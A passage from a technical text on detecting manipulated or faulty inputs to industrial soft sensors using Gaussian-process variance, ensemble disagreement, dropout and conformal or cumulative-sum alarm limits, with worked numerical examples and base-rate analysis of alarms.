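Fitting then tends to assign long length scales to inputs that barely affect the output. Suppose the two-point example had a second, irrelevant input with a length scale of 100. Moving it by 3, which would be extreme for a standardised reading, would raise the variance at a training point only from 0.010 to 0.011. This is harmless for that input alone, since changing it hardly moves the estimate either, but the engineer loses evidence about the other inputs. A fitted Gaussian process would probably give the third thermometer in the previous section a long length scale, and the model's variance would then hardly respond when that thermometer disagreed with the other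 two. Mahalanobis distance does not depend on how the inputs relate to the output, which is a reason to use it alongside the variance.

### Saturation

The variance cannot exceed σ_f². In the table it reaches 0.98 at input 4, so it can rise by only another 0.02 however far the input moves. The engineer therefore cannot use it to tell a slightly unfamiliar input from an absurd one. This ceiling alone does little harm, because the variance at every distant input still exceeds any limit set well below σ_f².

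The ceiling becomes a problem when ordinary inputs reach it too. With 23 independent standardised readings, the squared distance between two random samples averages 46. At ℓ = 1 the corresponding kernel value is exp(−23), about one ten-billionth, so even a few hundred training samples provide almost no information about a new input from the same distribution. Nearly every normal input then has a variance close to σ_f², so a 99 percent limit ends up at the ceiling and manipulated inputs cannot exceed it. A length scale of 5 raises the typical kernel value to 0.40 and restores some contrast, but makes the score less sensitive to a change in any one reading. Real plant readings are correlated, which reduces their effective number and eases the problem. *Gaussian Processes*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that the method loses efficiency beyond a few dozen input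 variables.

### Sparse approximations

Exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training samples, and Abusnina puts the practical limit at a few thousand samples. Most soft sensors use far fewer. For the 327 samples in Kim's impurity model, factorising the covariance matrix takes about six million arithmetic operations, a trivial number. Data sets are larger when the output is itself an instrument reading, because one reading a minute gives more than half a million samples a year.

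For data on that scale, sparse approximations summarise the training set with a smaller number of inducing inputs, whose positions the fitting procedure usually chooses. Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, compared two popular versions. One, called FITC, adds a noise term that is zero at an inducing input and grows to the prior variance away from all of them. A score from this model partly measures distance from the inducing inputs, so a reading can look novel even when training samples surround it. On 100 points from a one-dimensional test set, FITC with eight inducing inputs drove the noise variance almost to zero, whereas the exact model put the noise standard deviation at 0.274. With 15 inducing inputs on the full set of 200 points, FITC placed some of them at exactly the same position. The other version, a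 variational method called VFE, came close to the exact predictions on the 100 points, although Bauer and colleagues show that it tends to overestimate the noise.

Newer methods still approximate the variance. *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (2025) drops one term from its variance formula because the full version scales poorly with the size of the training set. On a wine data set with 1,599 samples and 11 inputs, both versions had the same prediction error and average log-likelihood, and dropping the term cut the run time from 0.15 to 0.03 seconds. These results are good evidence that the approximation works for ordinary prediction, but much weaker evidence that its variance is reliable at unusual inputs. An engineer can test this by fitting an exact model to a subset of the data and comparing its variances with the approximate ones at inputs well outside that subset.

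### Noise that hides the epistemic part

Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2019), in *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors*, found that in the most popular sparse method the total predictive variance consists mostly of constant observation noise. They trace this to the training objective. For each sample it contains

log N(y_i | m(x_i), σ_n²) − v(x_i)/(2σ_n²).

Raising σ_n² can account for a poor fit, but raising v(x_i) only adds a penalty. Fitting therefore attributes some of the function's variation to noise. They propose replacing σ_n² with σ_n² + v(x_i) in the first term and removing the second term, so that both variances can account for a poor fit. In their comparisons, this gave better-calibrated uncertainties.

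Exact models can make a similar error when the length scale is wrong. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with ℓ = 1, σ_f = 1 and σ_n = 0.1, then fixed ℓ at 3 and refitted the other two settings. The noise standard deviation rose to 0.89 and the signal standard deviation to 1.16, so the fitted model was a slowly varying function with a lot of noise. Its total variance can range only from 0.79 near plentiful data to 2.14 far from any data, a factor of 2.7, whereas the factor could approach 100 under the correct settings.

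If σ_n² is the same everywhere, v(x) and v(x) + σ_n² rank all inputs in the same order, so limits set at the same percentile produce identical alarms. Adding the constant does matter if the limit is a multiple of the normal value, such as twice the usual variance. The more serious loss occurs during fitting, when the noise level is misattributed and v(x) hardly varies between inputs. Subtracting σ_n² afterwards does not restore the lost contrast. It is still sensible to use v(x) as the score and to check which quantity the software returns, since packages differ.

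### Variance as the width of a band

So far a high variance has been the alarm. A different kind of detector predicts each instrument's reading from the other instruments and raises an alarm when the actual reading is too far from the prediction. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* describes earlier detectors of this type, some of them built on Gaussian processes. Li, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, in *Adversarial Gaussian Process Regression in Sensor Networks*, a poster whose subject also became a 2021 book chapter, give the rule for reading y_i as an alarm whenever

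|y_i − m_i| > z s_i,

where m_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation predicted from the other readings and z is a normal quantile, 2.58 for a 99 percent band. They applied it to temperature, level and pressure readings from the Tennessee Eastman problem, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark.

Like Mahalanobis distance, a band of this kind detects broken correlations. In the example column, x2 has an expected value of 0.9 x1 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the 99 percent band extends 1.12 above and below the expected value. At (1.5, 0), x2 is 1.35 below its expected value, which is outside the band and triggers an alarm. At (1.5, 1.5), it is only 0.15 above and passes.

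Here a larger s_i makes the test more lenient, the opposite of its earlier effect. If the output of the two-point model is now an instrument reading to be checked against another instrument, the 99 percent band, including the noise, is ±0.36 at input 0 and ±1.56 at input 1. At input 1 the band runs from about −1.03 to 2.09, so the check would pass any reading between the two values in the training data and many outside them. Far from the data, the band widens to ±2.59.

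An attacker facing a variance alarm does best to keep the inputs where training data are plentiful, but one facing a band gains from unfamiliar inputs, because the band widens as the prediction becomes less certain and leaves more room to alter the reading. Li, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos consider an attacker who can alter several correlated sensors. Such an attacker influences both the centre and the width of the band, so an engineer who installs only the band should put a separate limit on s_i. In the two-point model, a limit of 0.1 on v(x) would raise an alarm at input 1 before the wide band was applied.

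### How Gaussian-process soft sensors use the variance

Industrial work mostly uses the variance to judge how far to trust a prediction, assuming that the inputs are true. Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues (2026), in *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain*, used records from 13 to 14 production runs of a light-sensitive transistor. Making a batch takes months, so engineers want to predict the device's gain from the process recipe beforehand. The system uses a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel to calculate a standard deviation for each prediction, then converts it into a tier of trust for the engineer. About half the variation in gain lies between runs, and the recipe cannot account for all of it. Two runs with the same recipe get the same variance score, even if something unrecorded in one has changed the product.

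Amirabgir and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Han and colleagues that uses the variance to decide where to measure. A chemical plant could similarly send a sample to the laboratory whenever the variance is high. This would improve the model efficiently, but it would direct samples away from manipulated inputs that resemble the training data. In bioprocessing, *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026) uses Gaussian-process regression to estimate glucose concentration, partly because the method suits small data sets and quantifies its uncertainty. The paper mentions automatic feeding control as an eventual use, where a false estimate would directly affect the process.

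Abusnina reviews older applications of Gaussian-process variance. One soft sensor for the melt flow rate of polypropylene combines several Gaussian processes and gives less weight to those with higher variance. A predictive controller uses the variance to steer the process away from regions where its model is uncertain. Grosse and colleagues, whose experiments appear in later sections, are among the few to have tested Gaussian-process uncertainty on deliberately altered inputs.

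The thesis's case study shows how much the estimate can depend on one reading. It simulates a reactor in which a Gaussian process estimates a concentration from seven flow, temperature and level readings, and a controller acts on the estimate. When a disturbance went outside the range of the training data, the confidence interval widened, as it should. Abusnina then simulated the failure of a thermometer on an inlet stream. The mean squared error rose from 0.77 in normal operation to 830.8 at steady state, which means the typical error rose from about 0.9 to about 29 percentage points. Abusnina tried to make the estimate more tolerant of the failure by preprocessing the inputs, but did not use the variance to detect the failure.

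The same soft sensor adapts to process changes. Every 90 minutes, when a laboratory result arrives, it adds the new sample to its training data, removes the most similar old one and refits the model. If someone is altering the readings at that moment, the altered readings enter the training data too. In the two-point example, one new sample at input 1 would cut the variance there from 0.36 to 0.010, whatever the laboratory result was. The estimate at that input would also move close to the laboratory value, so the next comparison with the laboratory would look normal. To avoid this, an engineer can let the estimating model adapt but compute the warning score from a separate model whose training data change only after someone has reviewed them.

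## Using ensemble disagreement as a warning

A neural network normally gives an estimate without a variance. An engineer can still gauge uncertainty by training several models for the same task and measuring how far apart their estimates are. In the comparisons by Okada and colleagues and by Khurshid and colleagues, this spread predicted model error better than checks on the inputs alone. Both comparisons used true readings, so they do not show how the spread responds to false ones.

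### Building an ensemble

The members of an ensemble must differ from one another, so an engineer can start each one from different random weights, train each on a different sample of the data, or give each a different subset of the inputs.

Random starting weights are enough to make the neural networks in an ensemble differ, because training can end at many different solutions. Least squares has only one solution, so five linear soft sensors fitted to the same data would be identical, and their disagreement would be zero even at absurd readings. Linear models therefore need different training data, usually produced by the bootstrap, which draws n samples with replacement from the n available. Each model is then fitted to about 63 percent of the distinct samples, or roughly 207 of the 327 in Kim's impurity model.

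Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed estimating uncertainty with ensembles of neural networks. In their experiments, the bootstrap made results worse, while random initial weights and randomly ordered training data worked well. They recommend five networks, each trained on all the data.

Training pushes every member towards the measured values at the training inputs, so members that fit well give similar estimates there. Far from the data, training does not constrain their estimates, which still reflect their different starting weights. How quickly the estimates separate depends on the type of model. Networks built from the common ReLU unit are piecewise linear, so far enough out each one follows a straight line with its own slope, and the lines usually move steadily apart. A decision tree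 gives a constant estimate beyond its last split, so a random forest, which is an ensemble of such trees, has the same disagreement at a temperature just above its highest split as at one ten times higher. It is worth plotting the disagreement along a few directions that lead out of the training data before relying on it.

The disagreement among bootstrapped linear models approximates the least-squares variance given earlier, so, like Mahalanobis distance, it can miss manipulated readings that move together.

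Five members is also a small sample for measuring spread. Suppose the members' estimates at unfamiliar inputs were independent draws from a normal distribution. At about 3 percent of those inputs, the five estimates would by chance have a spread of less than a third of the distribution's standard deviation. With ten members, this would happen at less than 0.1 percent of those inputs.

### Separating disagreement from noise

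Each network in a deep ensemble has two outputs, an estimate μ_m(x) and a noise variance σ_m²(x). Training minimises

½ log σ_m² + (y − μ_m)² / (2σ_m²)

averaged over the samples. A network can reduce the penalty for a poor fit by predicting more noise, but the logarithm makes this costly where the fit is good. If μ* is the average of the M estimates, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give the variance of the whole ensemble as

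σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ*².

Rearranging this gives

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)².

The left-hand sum is the average predicted noise, and the right-hand sum is the disagreement. This is the law of total variance again, with M networks in place of all the plausible parameter values.

Suppose five networks estimate a concentration. The table gives their estimates for a true input, a manipulated version of it, and an unfamiliar input.

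| Input | Estimates | Mean | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.06 |
| Manipulated readings | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.06 |
| Unfamiliar readings | 5, 7, 4, 6, 8 | 6.0 | 1.41 |

The manipulation has shifted the ensemble's estimate by 1.0 without changing the disagreement. This can happen when the false readings match those the plant produces at a concentration of 6.0, because all five networks have learned the right answer for those readings. The unfamiliar input has the same mean estimate but more than 20 times the disagreement, so any sensible limit would flag it.

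The warning score should be the disagreement alone because, as with a Gaussian process, the noise term can hide a rise in disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call this an inferior measure of uncertainty, based on a test with 20 noisy samples from a cubic curve. But they wanted to measure a prediction's full uncertainty, which has to include the noise, and a check for unfamiliar readings doesn't need the noise term.

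### Monte Carlo dropout

Training and running five networks costs five times as much as one. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread from a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training. An engineer passes the same readings through the network T times, with different units off each time, and computes

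μ = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t and variance = (1/T) Σ (ŷ_t − μ)².

*Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (2019) describes dropout as a way to approximate an ensemble of exponentially many networks with little computation. *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* (2019) uses the variance as a hint of early-stage faults. Dropout must be adapted for recurrent networks, which read a sequence of measurements and carry an internal state between time steps. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) keeps the same units off for the whole sequence, so that each pass corresponds to one fixed network.

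The dropout variance can behave very differently from the disagreement of separately trained models. As a simple illustration, take the linear soft sensor of the example column, keep its coefficients, and apply dropout at a rate of 10 percent to its two inputs. Each reading is then either set to its mean of 0 or divided by 0.9, and the variance of the estimate is

(0.1/0.9) × (0.05² x1² + 0.05² x2²).

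This gives a standard deviation of 0.024 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the score cannot detect a broken correlation. The score is higher at (1.5, 1.5) than at (1.5, 0), while Mahalanobis distance ranks them the other way. The formula also has no term for the number of training samples. Real networks can do better because they usually apply dropout to internal units, some of which may respond to the difference between the trays. But an engineer should check that the score rises at broken correlations before using it as an alarm.

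Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raise a related objection. The result of Bayesian inference depends on the training data, so dropout can hardly be a sensible approximation to it unless someone tunes the dropout rate on those data. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Dropout gave confident answers for some of the letters, whereas the ensemble became less certain as they added members.

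### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The software draws several sets of weights from this distribution and compares their estimates, so each set acts as a member of an ensemble. Computing the distribution exactly is impractical for most networks, so methods approximate it in different ways.

In *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with deep ensembles and dropout. One of their soft sensors estimates leftover carbon monoxide in an ammonia plant from 26 process measurements. They trained it on the first 80 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. One of their measures was the average gap between an interval's stated and actual coverage. For example, if 90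 percent intervals contain the true value only 80 percent of the time, the gap at that level is 0.10.

A single network that predicts its own noise had an average gap of 0.032. An ensemble of four networks reduced the gap to 0.021, and using 64 or 128 networks did not reduce it further. Dropout was worse than the single network, with a gap of 0.076 for four passes and 0.106 for 64. The paper's proposed method trains a second network to generate plausible sets of weights, and its gap was about 0.009 with four sets. Rankings changed with the task. A simpler Bayesian method that treats every weight as independent did badly on the ammonia plant, with a gap of 0.091, but came second on a linear soft sensor for penicillin production.

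These figures describe whole intervals, including noise, on ordinary plant data. A method could score well by predicting the noise accurately, even if its disagreement barely rises at unfamiliar readings. For the same reason, the small benefit from extra networks doesn't justify stopping at four if the disagreement will be used as an alarm.

### Errors that all members share

Disagreement shows only the part of the error that differs between members. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Over many inputs, the average squared disagreement is

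s²(1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M,

while the variance of the ensemble mean's error is

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

With five members and a correlation of 0.9, the typical disagreement is 0.28s and the typical error of the mean is 0.96s, more than three times as large. Adding members hardly helps, since even with very many the figures would be 0.32s and 0.95s.

Ensemble members make correlated errors for several reasons. Members trained on the same laboratory results reproduce the same mistakes, so if the laboratory instrument read 0.2 too high for a year, every estimate has that offset. Members that take inputs from the same instruments cannot respond to a loss of catalyst activity that leaves those readings unchanged. Networks of similar design also tend to fill gaps in the data in similar ways, for instance by fitting the same smooth curve across a sharp bend in the real relationship.

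Kaneko and Funatsu (2014), in *Applicability Domain in Classification and Regression Analyses*, found that ensembles could set a suitable applicability domain for regression, but warned users to watch for bias in the predicted values. A bias common to all members leaves their spread unchanged. For classification, the domains were too wide, so they set a limit on data density first and used the ensemble only for inputs that passed it. The same order makes sense for a soft sensor, since a density limit can catch readings far from the training data even when the members agree. It will not catch the manipulated input in the table if the plant often operates near that input's values.

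Manipulation introduces another shared error, because every member receives the same false reading. For a small change a, member m's estimate shifts by about g_m · a, where g_m contains its sensitivities to the inputs. Disagreement changes only to the extent that these shifts differ. If the sensitivities differ by 6 percent from member to member, a change that moves the average estimate by 1.0 makes the shifts differ by only about 0.06. More accurate members tend to have more similar sensitivities, so improving the soft sensor can make this kind of manipulation harder to detect.

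The digit experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues includes a harmless example of the problem. The networks agreed more about "I", which looks like the digit 1, than about any other letter.

### Members that read different instruments

Ensemble members that differ only in their starting weights disagree mainly where the training data has gaps. Using different types of model, such as a linear regression, a Gaussian process and a neural network, can also reveal errors caused by how one model extrapolates. Neither approach helps when the false readings look normal and every member uses them. Detecting those readings requires giving some members information that the attacker has not changed.

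The third thermometer of the example column can supply it. The existing soft sensor reads x1 and x2. Let a second one use only x3, whose correlation with each of the others is 0.9. With plenty of training data its formula would be

estimated impurity = 2.0 + 0.09 x3 percent.

In normal operation, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.037 percentage points, so the 99 percent limit is about 0.096. If the true readings are all 0 and an attacker changes x1 and x2 to 1.5, the estimates become 2.15 and 2.00, and their difference of 0.15 raises an alarm. An ensemble whose members all use x1 and x2 would have missed this change, however many members it had.

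The extra member is less accurate than the main soft sensor, so the two differ even when nothing is wrong, and the limit has to allow for that. The extra member stops helping if the attacker can alter x3 as well.

Highly correlated readings are not necessarily independent evidence. In *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, Zong, Jia and He (2026) point out that two variables may be correlated because they share an instrument, the plant's software calculates one from the other, or a controller links them. In their method, a large language model reads descriptions of each variable before training. A small numerical model then predicts each reading from other suitable readings and corrects the reading when it conflicts with the prediction.

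They compared this way of choosing references with choosing them by correlation. On simulated penicillin batches with corrupted readings, one of their networks had a mean absolute error of 2.94 without correction. References chosen by correlation reduced the error to 1.27, and references chosen by meaning reduced it to 0.66. This supports choosing ensemble members by what their instruments measure and how they measure it, although the method corrects inputs and doesn't give an uncertainty score.

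Two separate thermometers may still send their readings through the same input module or network gateway, where one intruder could change both. An engineer designing such an ensemble should therefore list the instrument, the signal path and any intermediate calculation behind every reading, and keep these separate between members as far as possible.

### What researchers have tested

Soft sensors that report uncertainty are well established in research. Lee, Bae and Kim (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware soft sensor using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, produced intervals without losing accuracy compared with a standard network. They wanted operators to know when an unexpected situation or noisy inputs made an estimate untrustworthy. *Probabilistic machine learning based soft-sensors for product quality prediction in batch processes* used Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks and networks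 that predict their own noise to predict the final viscosity of an industrial liquid. A single network that predicts its own noise has no ensemble disagreement to monitor, so its uncertainty is a poor candidate for a warning score.

Ding, Loo and colleagues (2023) came closer to tampering in *A Zero-Shot Soft Sensor Modeling Approach Using Adversarial Learning*. Because engineers seldom have data on every way a sensor can fail, they trained a two-stage, uncertainty-aware recurrent network on fault-free data and used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the model, as stand-ins for faulty readings. On the Tennessee Eastman simulation and a real multiphase flow process, accuracy did not fall significantly when sensors failed. They aimed to keep the estimate steady and reported results for faults, so the paper gives no detection rate for manipulated inputs.

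Training of this kind could even make a disagreement alarm less sensitive. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offer a version as an optional step, which trains each network to give the original answer at a slightly altered input. If it succeeds, a small manipulation shifts the estimate less, but the members may also disagree less about it. An engineer who adopts this step should measure both effects.

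Studies of more recent soft sensors leave the same gap. Ma and colleagues did not test their method on manipulated inputs. In *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model examples of past readings and asked it for the quality value. They formed an interval from ten repeated runs and also asked the model to state its confidence between 0 and 1. The runs used the same model at its most repeatable setting, so they had fewer sources of variation than separately trained networks. Tong and colleagues tested robustness by removing up to half of the readings. The stated confidence fell as more readings went missing, but a plausible false value is harder to detect than a missing one.

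*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, addresses attacks directly with a defence that combines adversarial training and attack detection. Zong and colleagues altered readings in their tests with offsets, slow drift, scaling errors, spikes and lost values, but they chose these to represent faults rather than attacks. Their correction reduced the error in 46 of 47 such cases on the penicillin simulator. They designed it to ignore changes that affect many variables at once, because a real change in operation looks like that. When they shifted 22 variables together, it did not correct the vessel volume, the reading they examined in detail.

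## Setting the alarm limit and interpreting an alarm

The calculations so far have mostly used 99 percent limits. With one estimate a minute, such a limit gives about 14 false alarms a day, or 101 a week. It is better to decide first how many false alarms the operators can investigate, and then calculate the limit from that number.

### From a weekly number of alarms to a limit

The engineer divides records of normal operation into three consecutive blocks. The first is for training the soft sensor and its warning scores, the second for setting the limits, and the third for testing them. Each block should cover whole weeks. Readings a minute apart are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training rows into the second block. These near-copies would have misleadingly low nearest-neighbour distances and Gaussian-process variances, which would make the limit too low.

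Nobody can prove that old records are free of manipulation, but the engineer can choose periods when the laboratory results agreed with the estimates and exclude periods with known instrument faults. Records of start-ups and unusual feeds should stay in if the check will run during them, because otherwise they will raise an alarm each time they recur.

The next step is to compute the score for every row in the second block and choose a tolerable number of false alarms. At one reading a minute, a week has 10,080 readings, so one false alarm a week is a rate of 1/10,080, or about 0.01 percent. If three scores share that allowance, each gets a third of it. The limit for each score is set so that only its allowed fraction of the rows exceeds it.

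Lowering the false-alarm rate weakens detection. In the example column, the limit on squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 9.21 at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to 18.44 at one false alarm a week, so the input (1.5, 0), whose squared distance is 11.84, no longer raises an alarm.

Finally, the engineer applies the limit unchanged to the third block and counts the alarms. The expected number over eight weeks is eight, and if the alarms occur independently, a count from 3 to 14 is consistent with that. Twenty alarms would be a sign that the limit is too low or that the plant has changed since the second block. If the engineer then adjusts the limit, they need new data to test it.

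### Theoretical, empirical and conformal limits

| Limit | How the engineer sets it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | From a formula for the score's distribution | Usually normal readings with a known mean and covariance |
| Empirical quantile | At a percentile of clean scores | Many clean scores, and future scores that follow the same distribution |
| Conformal | At a slightly higher rank among the clean scores | Clean scores and new scores that are exchangeable |

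A theoretical limit needs little data, but it can be badly wrong if the readings are not normally distributed. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) compares such limits on normal and exponential data. Control charts traditionally place their limits three standard deviations from the mean, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27 percent for normal data but e⁻⁴, or 1.8 percent, for exponential data. Gaussian-process variance and ensemble disagreement generally have no simple formula for the limit, so it has to be set from data.

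Conformal calibration corrects the empirical quantile for sample size. With n clean scores and a chosen false-alarm rate α, Burger sets the limit at the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 scores and a rate of 1 percent, this is the largest score. A new clean score exceeds it with probability 1/101, just under 1 percent. Using the 99th smallest score instead would raise the probability to 2/101, almost double the intended rate.

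A lower alarm rate requires more clean data, because the rank in the formula cannot exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For one-minute readings, a rate of one alarm a week therefore requires at least 10,079 clean scores, or about a week of operation. With only a week of data, a single extreme minute would determine the limit, so several months would be better.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 independent scores and a target of 1 percent, a plant's actual false-alarm rate would lie between about 0.5 and 1.6 percent for nine out of ten sets. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. It therefore holds even for a useless score. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which uses a conformal limit to detect attacks, cautions that the limit does not prove that attacks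 can be separated from normal data. The paper's false-alarm rate of 0.001, with readings every ten seconds, gives a false alarm about every three hours, or 60 a week.

A conformal check can also display a p-value, the share of clean scores at least as high as the new one. Burger proposes plotting it on a chart with a single line at α, so operators don't need to understand the underlying model. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) computes a similar number but gives past scores different weights.

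### When the plant changes

Scores are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. This condition is weaker than independence, but plant data often violate it. Suppose the example column spends 10 percent of its time on a second feed, and the limit is set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate overall. If all the scores above the limit come from the second feed, the false-alarm rate is 10 percent on that feed and zero on the first.

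A separate limit for each feed corrects this. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) found a similar effect when calibrating on stretches of data of different lengths together. Some lengths had too many false alarms and others too few, and calibrating each length separately restored the intended rate. If the limit depends on the operating mode, an attacker also has a reason to alter the mode signal, so the engineer should protect it like any other input.

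Gradual change needs a different remedy. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes a check for false sensor data that handles seasonal drift by adjusting α according to the error rate observed so far. In a plant, this would keep the number of alarms steady through a hot summer. But an automatic adjustment that treats every alarm as false would also loosen the limit during a long manipulation, so a person should review the alarms before they influence the limit.

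### Why false alarms come in groups

A column takes time to warm or cool, so a score above the limit in one minute will probably be above it in the next. The 14 daily alarms at a 1 percent limit may come from 14 scattered minutes or from one unusual 14-minute period. Operators would treat that period as one alarm, so the engineer should count episodes as well as minutes.

Dependent readings also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If readings follow a simple process in which those one minute apart have a correlation of 0.95, a week of 10,080 readings gives an estimate of the mean only as precise as one from about 260 independent readings, and the week's few extreme scores may all come from the same afternoon.

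One solution is to calibrate on whole days. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of failure warnings for robots, takes the largest deviation in each successful run and sets the limit from those maxima. This bounds the share of successful runs that contain any false alarm. A plant engineer could record the highest score of each clean day and apply the conformal formula to these scores. Limiting false alarms to 5 percent of clean days requires at least 19 clean days for calibration. The days still have to be exchangeable, but the minutes within a day can depend on one another in any way. ConfGuard, covered in a later section, calibrates over whole equipment histories.

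### Persistence rules and cumulative sums

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several consecutive scores exceed the limit. With independent readings and a 1 percent limit, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in two years. The benefit is much smaller with real readings because successive readings are correlated. If each score above the limit has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, there are 2.9 runs of high scores a day, and 1.8 of them last long enough to raise an alarm. Reducing false alarms to less than one a week would require 15 consecutive high scores. An alarm would then come at least 14 minutes after the first high score, and a shorter manipulation would raise none.

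A cumulative sum (CUSUM) can respond to a change that is too small to exceed a limit on any single reading. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, define it as

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + z_k − b),

where z_k is the current score and b is an allowance slightly above its normal average. The check raises an alarm when S_k exceeds a limit τ, and then resets the sum to zero. In normal operation the sum keeps returning to zero, whereas a persistent rise in the score makes it climb.

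In the example column, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 2, so b could be 3. If successive readings were independent, a cumulative-sum limit of τ = 23.4 would give one false alarm a week on average, the same rate as a limit of 18.44 on single readings. If an attacker adds one standard deviation to x1 and leaves it there, the average squared distance rises to 7.3. The single-reading limit flags 3.3 percent of the altered readings, so it takes 30 minutes on average to raise an alarm. The cumulative sum increases by about 4.3 a minute and raises an alarm after six or seven minutes.

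The allowance can hide small changes. A constant change of less than 0.44 in x1 keeps the average below 3, so the sum does not tend to rise steadily. Dependence is also a problem here, because a slow natural swing accumulates in the same way as a manipulation. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) points out that, even with ideal noise, there is no closed formula for the alarm limit τ of a cumulative sum. An engineer can find τ by running the sum over clean records in their original order and counting the alarms.

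Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared a test with memory and one without on a water-treatment testbed, each with a false-alarm probability of 0.01. Both detected a false acidity reading. When they altered an acid pump so that it ignored commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped, only the test with memory raised an alarm. In a poster on the same work, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, they recommend plotting the time between false alarms against the damage that undetected attacks can do. An engineer can then see how much more damage an undetected attack could do if the test is set to give fewer false alarms.

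### The chance that an alarm means manipulation

Suppose that one day in 1,000 is manipulated, that 90 percent of manipulated days raise an alarm, and that 5 percent of clean days do. If M stands for a manipulated day and A for a day with an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(M | A) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.018.

In 1,000 days there are on average 0.9 correct alarm days and 50 false ones, so the chance that the inputs were manipulated on an alarm day is about 1.8 percent. This is still 18 times the chance before the alarm. On a day without an alarm, the chance is about 1 in 9,500.

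| Manipulated days with an alarm | Clean days with an alarm | Chance that an alarm day is manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 50% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would make an alarm much stronger evidence of manipulation, whereas perfect detection would add little. For an alarm day to be as likely to involve manipulation as not, there could be no more than one false alarm day in about three years. If the limit gave each one-minute reading an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, practically every clean day would have an alarm, so an alarm day would be almost no evidence of manipulation.

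Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this calculation for a computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. If each intrusion affects ten records, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and suggests that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

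The rate of one day in 1,000 is an assumption. Most plants have no record of manipulation to estimate a rate from, and an attacker does not choose days at random, so the engineer should repeat the calculation for several plausible rates. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries, advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

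Further evidence can raise the probability of manipulation. Suppose a laboratory result disagrees with the soft sensor's estimate on 80 percent of alarm days with manipulation and 10 percent of alarm days without it. A disagreement then raises the probability of manipulation from 1.8 to about 13 percent.

### Four possible causes

Murguia and Ruths treat attacks as "induced faults" and apply the same test to faults and attacks. The patterns below can help distinguish the causes of an alarm, although none is conclusive.

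| Cause | Usual pattern | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Any pattern, in the readings the attacker can alter | The value at the instrument itself, and access logs |
| Instrument fault | One reading jumps, freezes or goes to the end of its range | A second instrument, or a technician's test |
| Drift | One reading departs from the others over weeks | Calibration records |
| New operating state | Several related readings move together | The operators' log, feed records and a laboratory sample |

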